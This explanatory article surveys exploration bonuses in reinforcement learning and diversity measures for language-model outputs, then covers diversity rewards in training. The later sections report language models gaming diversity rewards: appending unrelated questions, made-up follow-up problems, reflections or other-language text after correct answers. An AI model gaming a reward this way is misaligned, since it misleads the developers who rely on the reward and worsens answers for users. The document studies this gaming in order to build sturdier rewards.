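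Novelty bonuses can also lead an agent to pass up information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent permanently chooses between two modes. "Inspect" reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the machine's display off. "Play" doesn't reveal this but keeps the display on, which shows a digit and a random color after each button press. The agent already knows the rule that produces these outputs, and it can hear the alarm in either mode.

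Inspecting gives strictly better evidence than playing. An agent that inspected could use the known rule to simulate what the display would have shown, but one that played cannot work out the answer inspecting would have given, because an alarm that has stayed silent for any length of time may still ring later.

Each observation has one of four labels, and the Nth appearance of a label earns the usual bonus of 1/√N. Viteri and colleagues proved that if the agent collects bonuses for any fixed number of steps that is at least 64, every policy that maximizes the expected total bonus skips the inspection.

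The proof applies the arithmetic from the help page. After an inspection, the display is off and the alarm is usually silent, so every observation is a zero except the answer and possibly a single ring. Over 100 steps, the total bonus is therefore at most 18.6 + 2, or 20.6. An agent that plays can earn at least 25 by making half of its observations nonzero. The display's outputs give the agent no information, but they raise its bonus by spreading its visits over more labels.

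Several other rewards have the same fault on this machine. Rewards for surprising observations favor the display because its colors are unpredictable. Empowerment, a reward for influence over future observations, also favors it because the buttons change the digits. In separate small examples, the researchers found that three further rewards can favor policies that miss available information. One rewards varied actions and outcomes, another rewards visiting states evenly, and the third rewards learning skills that lead to distinguishable states.

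Rewards based on changes in the agent's beliefs did better. Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's probabilities for the possible worlds, and Brier gain is a similar reward based on squared changes in those probabilities. Both favor inspecting when added up over a fixed number of steps, however many. But over unlimited time all policies tie, because an agent that only waits will eventually hear any alarm that rings.

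Two other measures of belief change also favor inspecting the alarm, but they fail in an example where one option reveals four unknown bits at once and the other reveals three of them one at a time. Both measures favor learning only three bits, because several small changes of belief add up to more reward than one large change. Splitting the learning into steps raises the reward here, just as splitting a state does under a count bonus.

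These results describe the best policies for each reward in environments built to expose that reward's faults, and they do not show how often a trained system would find those policies.

### Counting classes of states

The most direct remedy is to count visits to classes of states. In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) gave each state a short code and used the bonus β/√n, where n is the number of visits to states with that code. Their simplest method calculates k random weighted sums of the numbers that describe the state and records only the sign of each, so similar states tend to get the same code. A larger k divides the states into finer classes.

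They tested three ways of making the codes on Atari games: from the raw pixels, from simplified screens, and from features that a neural network had learned. The average scores for three of the games were:

| Basis for the codes | *Solaris* | *Venture* | *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,758 | 121 | 0 |
| Raw pixels | 2,897 | 263 | 0 |
| Simplified screens | 1,201 | 616 | 238 |
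| Learned features | 4,467 | 445 | 75 |

The bonus formula was the same throughout, so the differences between the last three rows come from how the codes merged states. Simplified screens gave the best result in two games, but in *Solaris* they did much worse than no bonus.

Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, found a similar trade-off in MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks. Each observation includes a picture of the surroundings, a text message and some statistics, including a time counter, so no observation repeats within an attempt. NovelD, a method that gives a bonus only for first visits, failed completely when it counted whole observations. When it counted only the agent's position, it did very well on tasks that required finding a way through rooms but failed all the tasks that required a skill, such as using a magical object. When it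 counted only the messages, it did very well on the skill tasks but poorly on the navigation tasks.

For the help page, counting the text alone brings the total back to 18.6. On the alarm machine, a developer could group everything the display shows with the alarm's silence in one class, and put the inspection's answer in another. Over 100 steps, inspecting would then earn about 0.9 more than playing. But the developer would have to know in advance which outputs are uninformative, and an agent explores partly because nobody knows this.

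Grouping situations by observation can also count two situations as the same when they differ only in what happened before. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) describes agents trained to follow an invisible path, where each wrong step sent them back to the start. The novelty bonuses scored only the current observation, although success depended on remembering earlier mistakes. The bonus from Henaff and colleagues raised the success rate of an agent with one type of memory from 17% to 63%, but lowered that of an agent with no memory from 6% to almost zero. The bonus made agents visit more places, but this helped only those that could remember what they had found.

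### Features that keep only what the agent controls

Developers can use a model that predicts the agent's action from what came before and after it, like the one Baram and colleagues trained to find redundant actions, instead of choosing classes by hand. The features this model learns, called inverse dynamics features, need to include only things that the agent's actions affect. They can leave out the help page's clock, because it advances whatever the assistant does.

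Henaff and colleagues combined these features with a bonus that needs no cut-off between same and different. The bonus is large when a state's features point in a direction that few earlier states in the same attempt share. If every state had its own direction, the bonus would be about 1/N. When states have similar features, visiting one also lowers the bonus for the others. This method did well on both navigation and skill tasks in MiniHack without any hand-picked classes. It did significantly worse when the researchers replaced the learned features with random ones, so the choice of features explains much of its success. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) improved the results further by multiplying this bonus by a second bonus for novelty over the agent's whole training.

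Inverse dynamics features fail when the agent can trigger the noise. If the assistant has a button that changes the help page's picture at random, a changed picture is evidence that it pressed the button, so the features may keep information about the picture. The television in the maze slowed down agents with inverse dynamics features too, for this reason. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the same weakness.

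Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured how random observations affect exploration in a task where an agent drives a car in a valley. With inverse dynamics features, the agent explored 91% of the possible combinations of position and speed. When they added an action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers, the agent explored 13%.

Burda and colleagues warn that the features may also omit important parts of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect. On the alarm machine, the features would need to keep the display's digits, which depend on the buttons, but would not need to keep the alarm, which the buttons don't affect. A robot trained this way might likewise ignore a person entering the room.

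### Rewards for learning progress

A learning-progress reward depends on how much the agent's predictions improve, not on how wrong they are. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991, the same year as his prediction-error bonus. In the simplest version, the agent predicts what will happen, observes the result and updates its model. The reward is the error before the update minus the error after it. Random static gives no lasting improvement, and neither does a file name that the agent already predicts perfectly, so the average reward for both should soon be zero.

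In practice, a single before-and-after comparison is unreliable. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the version that uses one ended with an error of 2.94, worse than moving at random (2.35) but better than a count bonus (5.59) or rewarding raw error (7.11). Their own method trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate how much error will remain in each place after training, and rewards the current error minus that estimate. It ended with an error of 1.86, close to the 1.74 of a version given the true noise level. These results come from five runs on one small grid without obstacles, where random movement is unusually effective.

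Hou and colleagues tested a related method on harder tasks. Its reward is

reward = expected error of the previous model − error of the current model

where a separate network estimates the first term. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 possible states, the agent reached 1,434 states when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when its idle action replaced the view with a random photograph. Both were the best results among the methods tested. Without noise, another method was slightly ahead.

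Adding the noisy action to the car task reduced the method's coverage only from 77% to 67%. Several other methods covered more than 80% without noise, so this protection came with lower coverage in the noise-free task. With noise, the closest competitor reached 61%, but the results varied too much over five runs to establish that the method was better. The method also began to score in *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million.

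Learning-progress rewards may fade too quickly. Bellemare and colleagues proved that information gain, a common measure of learning, never exceeds 1 divided by the pseudo-count. Over 100 visits to one state, a bonus of 1/N, where N is the number of visits so far, adds up to 5.2, compared with 18.6 for 1/√N. Earlier theoretical work showed that no bonus capped at a fixed multiple of 1/N can guarantee nearly optimal behavior, because the agent may stop exploring too soon.

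Progress also depends on what the learner tries to predict. Viteri and colleagues studied compression progress, which rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of its past observations. In their example, one button reveals an unknown fact and the other gives a random bit. They proved that for any fixed way of measuring description length, the buttons can be assigned so that an agent can earn the maximum reward without learning the fact.

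### Rare states that look like noise

Suppose the help page shows an important fault warning about once in every 1,000 openings, at unpredictable times. The assistant has only a 10% chance of seeing it in 100 openings and needs about 3,000 openings for a 95% chance. All the remedies discourage the assistant from opening the page that often, because they are designed to make opening a familiar page less rewarding.

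They may also give the warning no credit when it appears. A coarse code may put it in the same class as the ordinary page, because the two differ by only one line of text. Inverse dynamics features may leave it out because it appears regardless of what the assistant does. An exact count of screens would have given the full bonus of 1 for the first warning on a page without a clock.

Under the formula from Hou and colleagues, the warning can reduce the reward. In an invented example, the model's error is 0 for the ordinary page and 5 when the warning appears. The expected error is then 0.005, so the reward is 0.005 for an ordinary opening and about −5 for the warning. Bhaskara and Wang's formula subtracts in the opposite order, so the reward is positive when the warning appears and slightly negative for every ordinary opening. Under both formulas, the average reward is about zero once the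 models have learned how often the warning appears, so the assistant has no reason to keep checking.

A developer who wants the assistant to look for such warnings can put them in a separate class or reward the assistant directly for finding them, but must first know what the warnings look like.

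## What diversity measures do with near-duplicates

A diversity measure gives one score to a whole set, whereas a novelty bonus compares each new observation with earlier ones. Developers use diversity scores to check whether training has narrowed a model's answers, or whether a set of test prompts is as varied as its size suggests. The score depends on what counts as different. A measure may compare the outputs' words, the distances between their embeddings, or the classes they belong to.

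Suppose a user asks an assistant what to do with an old file, and a developer samples ten answers. Nine recommend deleting the file, each in different words, and one recommends archiving it. Depending on the measure, these answers can score as high on diversity as ten unrelated texts or barely higher than a single answer.

### Word overlap

The simplest measures are based only on wording. Distinct-n is the number of different sequences of n words in a set of outputs, divided by the total number of such sequences. "Delete the old file" and "Remove that outdated document" together contain eight words, all different, so distinct-1 is 1, the highest possible score. "Delete the old file" and "Keep the old file" contain five different words out of eight, so distinct-1 is 0.63. Two wordings of the same advice therefore score higher than two opposite pieces of advice.

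Self-BLEU has the same weakness. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each output with all the others as references, then averages the scores. A high average means the outputs repeat each other, so researchers often report 1 minus Self-BLEU as the diversity.

Both measures respond to exact copies. For example, adding a second copy of every output halves distinct-n. But both count a paraphrase that shares no words with the original as entirely new.

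### Classes and effective numbers

One alternative is to count classes. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) introduced distinct-k, which is largely unrelated to distinct-n despite the similar name. A tester samples k answers to the same prompt, puts those that would be equally useful to the user in the same class, and counts the classes. For the ten answers about the file, distinct-10 is 2. It would also be 2 if five answers recommended deleting the file and five recommended archiving it, because the count ignores how common each class is.

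Ecologists often need to take this into account. There are eight species of great ape, but as Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, points out, 99.99% of all great apes are human, so there is effectively only one species. Hill numbers express this idea. If p_i is the share of class i, the Hill number of order q is

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1 − q))

At q = 1 this would mean dividing by zero, so ecologists use the limit as q approaches 1, which is the exponential of the entropy:

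D_1 = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

A Hill number is an effective number, meaning the number of equally common, completely different items that would give the same diversity. Ten equally common classes have a Hill number of 10 at every order. For the great apes, the Hill number is 8 at order 0 (D_0) but about 1.001 at order 1 (D_1).

If the developer counts all ten answers about the file as distinct, D_1 is 10. Merging the nine paraphrases changes only the partition, but it gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers D_1 to 1.38.

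The higher the order q, the less weight rare classes get. With the paraphrases merged, D_0 is 2, D_1 is 1.38 and D_2 is 1.22. Leinster says no single order is right, since scientists choose different ones for different purposes. The choice matters a lot for a developer looking for rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the rest are the same harmless answer, D_0 is 2 but D_1 is only 1.008.

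### Adding similarity

Hill numbers treat any two species as having nothing in common, an assumption that ecologists call the naive model. Under this model, a meadow with ten equally common grasses is as diverse as one with ten equally common plants from unrelated families. If botanists reclassify one of the grasses as nine species, the meadow's diversity rises, although no plant in it has changed. Counting nine paraphrases as nine different answers is the same mistake, because it treats texts with nearly the same meaning as if they were unrelated.

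Merging similar items into classes avoids this, but somebody has to choose a cut-off. Gut microbe researchers, for example, have classified only a fraction of the species, so they cluster DNA sequences into artificial groups by methods that Leinster calls "somewhat arbitrary". In 2012, he and the mathematical biologist Christina Cobbold published a measure that uses the similarities between items directly.

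The Leinster-Cobbold measure requires a matrix Z, in which Z_ij is the similarity of items i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The average similarity of item i to an item drawn at random from the set, including i itself, is

(Zp)_i = Σ Z_ij p_j

where the sum runs over j. At order 1, the diversity is

exp(−Σ p_i ln (Zp)_i)

If different items have no similarity, (Zp)_i equals p_i and the result is the ordinary Hill number.

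In the example, each answer has a share of 0.1. Suppose the nine paraphrases have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the tenth answer. Then (Zp)_i is 0.1 + 8 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.82, for each paraphrase and 0.1 for the tenth answer. The diversity is 1.51, slightly more than the 1.38 from merging the paraphrases. If the paraphrases had a similarity of 0.5 to each other, the diversity would be 2.35. The measure therefore needs no cut-off between same and different, although someone still has to decide how to calculate similarity.

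Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed another effective number based on similarity. They put the similarities of n items in a matrix, divide it by n, and calculate its eigenvalues, which show how much of the set lies along each independent direction of variation. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so one can treat them as shares:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

where λ_i is the ith eigenvalue. Friedman and Dieng proved that if two items have a similarity of 1, merging them and adding up their shares leaves the score unchanged. They call this the identical-elements property. For example, a sample of 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares has the same score as one of each with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If blue diamonds and yellow squares have nothing in common, the score is 1.38.

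The property covers identical items but not near-duplicates. When the nine paraphrases have a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.82, 0.10 and eight of 0.01, and the Vendi Score is 2.14. The eight small eigenvalues represent differences among the paraphrases, and they add more to the score than their size might suggest. Suppose the developer samples 100 answers and gets 90 paraphrases, again with a similarity of 0.9, and ten identical recommendations to archive the file. The Vendi Score rises to 2.76, while the Leinster-Cobbold measure barely changes, from 1.51 to 1.52. The Vendi Score keeps rising slowly as paraphrases are added, as long as each one differs from the others in its own way. In practice, the number of dimensions in the embeddings limits this growth.

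### A case that average distance gets wrong

The most common embedding-based measure is the average distance between all pairs of outputs. Friedman and Dieng criticize it because it becomes less sensitive as diversity increases. In a large sample with m equally common and completely different classes, the average distance is about 1 − 1/m. Going from two classes to four raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99, while the Vendi Score doubles in both cases.

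Average distance can also rank sets in the wrong order. The table below compares the ten answers about the file with two other sets of ten. One contains five identical copies each of two unrelated messages. The other contains ten different messages about one topic, with a similarity of 0.5 between each pair. Distance is 1 minus similarity.

| Measure | Nine paraphrases and one other answer | Two messages, five copies each | Ten messages on one topic |
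|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Average distance | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Leinster-Cobbold, order 1 | 1.51 | 2.00 | 1.82 |
| Vendi Score | 2.14 | 2.00 | 5.35 |

Average distance rates two messages, each repeated five times, as more diverse than ten different messages. The Leinster-Cobbold measure at order 1 gives the same ranking. At order 2, it depends only on average similarity, so it always ranks sets of equal size in the same order as average distance. Friedman and Dieng explain that neither measure accounts for whether the items differ in the same respects or in separate ones. The Vendi Score does, so it ranks the ten different messages well above the two repeated ones. It also ranks the nine paraphrases and one other answer above an even split between two unrelated messages, for the same reason.

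None of these formulas can correct a bad similarity score. If an embedding model gave "Delete the file" and "Do not delete the file" a similarity of 0.9, all three similarity-based measures would treat these contradictory instructions as near-duplicates.

### A benchmark of 21 measures

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 embedding-based measures on datasets whose diversity they controlled. They varied the number of categories (variety), how evenly items were spread across them (balance), and how different the categories were (disparity). For each property, they built a sequence of five datasets with 10,000 items each and checked whether a measure put them in the right order, using a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect order. They repeated everything five times, both with artificial clusters of points and with Wikipedia sentences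 grouped by topic.

Six measures had correlations of at least 0.9 for variety, balance and disparity on the artificial data, with little difference between repetitions. None did on the Wikipedia sentences. The average correlation for average distance fell by about half, and the researchers recommend against using that measure. Graph Entropy did best on the sentences, with an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score.

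Graph Entropy is nevertheless a poor choice for detecting near-duplicates. For each text, it divides the distance to every other text by the sum of those distances and calculates the entropy of the resulting shares. It then adds up the entropies for all the texts. The division removes the scale, so ten paraphrases that are all 0.01 apart get the same score as ten unrelated texts that are all 1 apart. The benchmark could not reveal this problem because every dataset contained at least ten categories.

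Other measures react too strongly to duplicates. One of the 21 is the smallest distance between any two items, so a single repeated text reduces it to zero. On the Wikipedia sentences, it was zero at all five levels in nearly every repetition, probably because a few sentences appeared twice. Another measure, which averages the inverse of the distances, goes to minus infinity if the set contains an exact copy.

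The results also depended on the embedding model. With one model, average distance was weak on both variety and balance, while with another it was strong on balance but still weak on variety. With embeddings designed to capture writing style, the measures could not detect differences in topic. One of the researchers also checked 750 sentences and found that about 18% did not fit their topic labels.

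### Tests with near-duplicates and paraphrases

*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tests its own measure, also called PLDiv, on data with increasing redundancy. In its basic version, the measure joins all the items with the shortest possible network of lines, adds up the squared lengths of the lines and divides by four. An exact copy adds a line of length zero, so it doesn't change the score. A paraphrase at a distance of 0.1 adds 0.0025, so a hundred of them add as much as one unrelated text at a distance of 1. For the three sets in the table, PLDiv is 0.27, 0.25 and 0.56.

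The researchers took 400 instructions from a public dataset and replaced up to 75% of them with close neighbours of the rest, keeping the total at 400. They repeated this ten times, and the diversity measure PLDiv fell from 115.5 to 92.7 on average. It followed the share of unreplaced instructions more closely than the Vendi Score, distinct-n, Self-BLEU and two other measures did.

However, the "near-duplicates" were only loosely similar to the instructions they resembled. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.1 for random pairs from the same category. Many were probably different instructions on related subjects. The experiment therefore shows that PLDiv falls as a dataset's subjects become more repetitive, but is weaker evidence of how well it handles paraphrases. PLDiv also fell by only 20% when the share of unreplaced instructions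 fell by 75%, and a correlation can be high even when a measure changes too little.

In a second experiment, Ba and colleagues used real paraphrases. They took 90 problems, nearly all from a mathematics olympiad benchmark, each with two different solutions that reached the right answer. They gradually replaced the steps of one solution with paraphrases of the corresponding steps in the other. GPT-5.6 wrote and checked the paraphrases. After full replacement, the two solutions followed the same reasoning in different words. The table shows how much each measure changed on average and for how many problems it changed in that direction.

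| Measure | Average change | Problems with a change in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | +0.5% | 52 of 90 |
| Distinct-2 | −6.3% | 53 of 90 |
| 1 minus Self-BLEU | −17.9% | 66 of 90 |
| Vendi Score | −4.2% | 88 of 90 |
| PLDiv, basic version | −9.0% | 85 of 90 |
| PLDiv, version for loops | −59.5% | 86 of 90 |

Distinct-1 hardly changed, even though an entire line of reasoning had disappeared. Self-BLEU changed more than the Vendi Score on average, but in the wrong direction for about a quarter of the problems. The Vendi Score and PLDiv had an advantage because the researchers gave these two measures a map of which steps corresponded to each other. The map joined both solutions to the same question and final answer, forming a loop, so the test especially suited the version of PLDiv that measures loops.

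Ignoring exact copies is not always desirable. Ba and colleagues also compared the measures with people's ratings of sets of ten texts. In a story-completion task, 58% of the sets contained exact duplicates, and people's ratings closely followed the number of unique texts. PLDiv matched these ratings less well than those in other tasks. Among the 85 sets without duplicates, PLDiv had the highest correlation with people's ratings under all five embedding models, though never above 0.63.

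The Vendi Score stays the same if an item's probability is split among exact copies, but it changes if more copies are added to a sample. If the developer's sample had 99 identical recommendations to delete the file and one to archive it, the Vendi Score would be 1.06, compared with 1.38 for nine recommendations to delete and one to archive. PLDiv would be the same for both samples. A developer who wants to know what the assistant can recommend may prefer PLDiv or a count of classes, but the Vendi Score is more useful for measuring how varied the assistant's advice usually is.

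### How many different answers models give

Zhang and colleagues used distinct-k to compare 20 language models on 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation. They sampled ten answers per prompt from each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different answers per prompt and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Within a model family, smaller models often gave more different answers than larger ones. The smallest version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, averaged 5.66, and the largest averaged 3.03.

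When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the best car to get in 2023, the five replies they printed were worded differently but all recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight of the researchers answered the same question and named eight different cars. On 100 prompts, this small group from one institution gave more varied answers than most of the models.

The low counts reflect the answers models tend to produce and understate the range they can produce. When the researchers left the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, the three models they tested produced about as many different answers as the people did.

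A high count is not always good either, because ten incoherent answers may form ten classes. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta, had the highest count, 6.74, but came fifteenth out of 20 on a second score, which also considers each answer's quality and gives no credit for repeats. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests how closely models' outputs follow a requested probability distribution, also ranked this model near the bottom.

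The counts depend on a classifier that decides whether two answers are equivalent. *NoveltyBench* reports in its main text that the classifier matched human judgments on 79% of 100 test pairs, but its appendix gives 71%. Sorting ten answers takes at least nine of these decisions, so many individual counts are probably wrong. Large differences between models are more trustworthy than small ones.

More recent models also repeat themselves. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 open-ended questions and had a language model sort all ten into classes at once. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol averaged 3.67 different answers per question, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 3.58, and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 2.30. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because the researchers selected questions that had produced varied answers in a trial. Llama 3.3 70B,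 the only model in both studies, averaged 2.49 in the 2025 study and 2.82 in *MemBubble*.

Tan and colleagues also reported the entropy over classes, which accounts for how common each class is. GPT-6-Sol's average was 1.46 bits, the entropy of about 2.8 equally common classes. That is fewer than the 3.67 classes counted because some classes were much more common than others.

Adding memory systems that store a user's preferences from past conversations reduced the number of answer classes by 25% and the entropy by 34%, averaged over six models and five memory systems. The count alone would have understated the change, because the answers also became less evenly spread across the remaining classes. About a third of the questions had only one class of answer with memory, compared with 6% without it.

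Measures based on words can miss such differences. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B with ten different system prompts (standing instructions to the model). The answers scored 0.94 out of 1 for diversity on a measure of repeated word sequences, but another language model rated their diversity at only 2.6 out of 5. A better set of system prompts raised the rating to 3.5 but the word measure only to 0.96. In a smaller test with another model, the rating rose while a measure based on embeddings fell slightly.

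*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) compares semantic entropy over classes of ideas with Self-BLEU and average embedding similarity. The correlations varied across three sets of tasks, and the paper attributes this to Self-BLEU and embedding similarity mainly capturing differences in wording. A set of answers can therefore become more diverse by one measure and less diverse by another, which matters especially when developers train a model to raise one of these scores. Disagreement alone does not show which measure is right, since the model that gives the ratings can also be wrong.

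## How diversity rewards are gamed, and rewards computed over classes

Training a language model to give better answers often makes its answers more alike, so developers sometimes add a reward for diversity. The model then tends to learn the change that raises the diversity score while lowering its other rewards the least. Rewording an answer usually lowers those rewards very little, while changing its substance may make it worse.

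Suppose developers train the assistant to advise users about old files. Any recommendation to delete the file has a quality score of 0.9, and any recommendation to archive it has a score of 0.6. The developers then add half of the answer's diversity score, which runs from 0 to 1. Nearly all of the assistant's answers so far recommend deletion in the same words. With invented diversity scores, its next answer could earn these totals:

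| Next answer | Total with a word-based score | Total with a class-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, in the usual words | 0.9 + 0 = 0.90 | 0.9 + 0 = 0.90 |
| Delete, in new words | 0.9 + 0.30 = 1.20 | 0.9 + 0 = 0.90 |
| Archive | 0.6 + 0.40 = 1.00 | 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10 |

The word-based diversity score is higher for archiving than for new wording, but new wording still earns more reward overall because it doesn't reduce quality. Under the class-based score, new wording earns no bonus, so the assistant has to recommend something else to get one.

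### Irrelevant text after a correct answer

Measuring meaning instead of wording does not by itself prevent this. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, describe a method called DQO, which rewards diversity between embeddings. It samples several answers to a prompt and puts the similarities between their embeddings in a matrix L. The diversity of the group is the determinant of L, which equals the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. Training then maximizes

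total reward of the answers + α ln det(L) − reference penalty

where α sets the weight of diversity.

Unlike average distance, the determinant is close to zero when answers form tight groups, however far apart the groups are. The researchers tested both measures by training a model to recommend a city to visit and sampling 100 recommendations. The last column is the Hill number of order 1, calculated from their counts:

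| Training reward | Cities recommended | Share of the top two | Effective number of cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2 | 100% | 1.1 |
| Quality and average distance | 4 | 85% | 3.0 |
| Quality and determinant | 11 | 67% | 4.6 |

The determinant worked less well on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The researchers first used a task reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. This text could not lower the task reward, but the embedding covered the whole response, so different additions made the responses look different. In one example, the model correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then began an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5.

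Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that irrelevant responses would earn less. The model adapted to this too. In one response, after correctly adding up the length of a man's lunches and breaks, it made up and solved a second problem about walking the man's dog. Cutting off everything after the final answer would remove such additions, but a model could put them before the answer instead.

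The gaming stopped when the researchers replaced the answer check with a reward model that scores the entire response. With this reward, DQO solved 76.3% of the problems on a single attempt, about the same as training for quality alone (76.8%). It solved 91.2% at least once in ten attempts, compared with 87.9% for quality alone. Another method, which gives extra reward to improbable responses, scored twice as high as DQO on distinct-4, a measure of how varied the wording is, but solved only 80.4% of the problems in ten attempts. But a reward model only estimates quality, whereas the answer check is exact.

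### What caps, gates and penalties leave open

Capping the diversity bonus limits how much quality a model will give up for it. The logarithm in DQO's original formula has no lower limit, so it gives large rewards for small differences between near-duplicates. Chen and colleagues fixed this by adding 1 to each entry on the diagonal of the matrix. For two answers, the effect is as follows:

| Change in similarity | Gain without the cap | Gain with the cap |
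|---|---|---|
| From 0.99 to 0.90 (slight rewording) | 2.26 | 0.05 |
| From 0.90 to 0 (unrelated answer) | 1.66 | 0.23 |

Without the cap, slight rewording earns more than switching to an unrelated answer. With the cap, it earns about a quarter as much.

With a looser cap, which added 0.1 instead of 1, distinct-4 rose from 0.69 to 0.96 on a set of general instructions, but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. Halving the weight of diversity prevented most of the fall in quality. Even a strict cap limits only the size of the bonus, so a model can still gain by adding irrelevant text if the reward doesn't penalize it.

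Another remedy is to pay the bonus only for correct answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on competition math. The reward multiplied a correctness score of 0 or 1 by a diversity score, the share of a response's four-word sequences that appeared in none of the other responses to the same problem. Wrong answers therefore earned nothing, but the model still gamed the reward by adding reflections on the problem or text in other languages. After one correct answer, it wrote about which steps had felt "fuzzy", what it had learned and how hard the problem was for its level. The model solved slightly fewer problems on a single attempt than one trained without a diversity reward.

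A developer could add a penalty for switching languages, but that would not affect the reflections, which were in English. A length penalty would discourage both kinds of addition, but also solutions that need more steps. Neither penalty would stop a model from rewording a solution without making it longer. Each penalty removes one easy way to look different, and the model may then learn another, as happened when Chen and colleagues added their relevance correction.

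A quality gate is a minimum standard that a response must meet before its diversity counts. It can rule out many tricks at once if it examines the whole response. Rules about length or format are much weaker, because nonsense can satisfy them. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested 13 interventions on conversations among language models. Only reinforcement learning to increase diversity significantly increased the embedding distance between separate conversations. In the transcripts, the conversations had degenerated into repetitive and often nonsensical text, but each repeated different text, so the distances between them grew.

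Not every kind of meaningless variation increased the distance between embeddings. When Kong and colleagues made one model's word choice much more random, its vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but the average distance between conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. A developer cannot assume that an embedding measure that detects one kind of nonsense will detect others.

### DARLING: a reward for being in a different class

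Li and colleagues tested the lexical reward on math to compare it with their own method, DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), which gives no credit for new wording unless the response belongs to a different class. DARLING builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method that samples a group of responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. GRPO usually also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

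DARLING samples eight responses to each prompt. A small model, trained on people's judgments of whether two responses are equivalent, compares the responses and sorts them into classes. The diversity of a response is the share of the other responses that belong to a different class:

diversity of response i = (number of responses outside i's class) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of responses. The reward is then

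reward = quality × diversity

with the diversity scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two has a diversity of 2/3, and the others have a diversity of 1.

Suppose that six of eight responses recommend deleting a file, one recommends archiving it and one recommends renaming it. Each deletion response has a diversity of 2/7, however much its wording differs from the others, and the archiving and renaming responses each have a diversity of 1. If all eight have the same quality, the reward for archiving or renaming is 3.5 times the reward for deletion. Training therefore makes archiving and renaming more common, which reduces their advantage.

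Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. They measured quality by how often GPT-4o preferred a response to one from GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length. For diversity, they used the count of different answers in ten samples from *NoveltyBench* and a distinct-4 score:

| Training | Preferred | Different answers in ten | Distinct-4 |
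|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| Quality × new four-word sequences | 53.8% | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |

Training for quality alone reduced the number of different answers by more than half but lowered distinct-4 by only about one percentage point. The lexical reward raised distinct-4 almost as much as DARLING did but recovered less than half of the lost answers. Both diversity rewards also improved quality, perhaps because a model that tries more kinds of answer during training finds more good ones.

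The count of different answers is not fully independent of DARLING's reward. Different classifiers produced the two, but both had learned from the *NoveltyBench* annotations, so they may share some errors that the model could exploit. The math results avoid this problem because a program checked the answers. For these, the researchers trained a second classifier to recognize whether two solutions use different strategies. The table gives averages over four sets of competition problems for a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family:

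| Training | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Correctness only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × new four-word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

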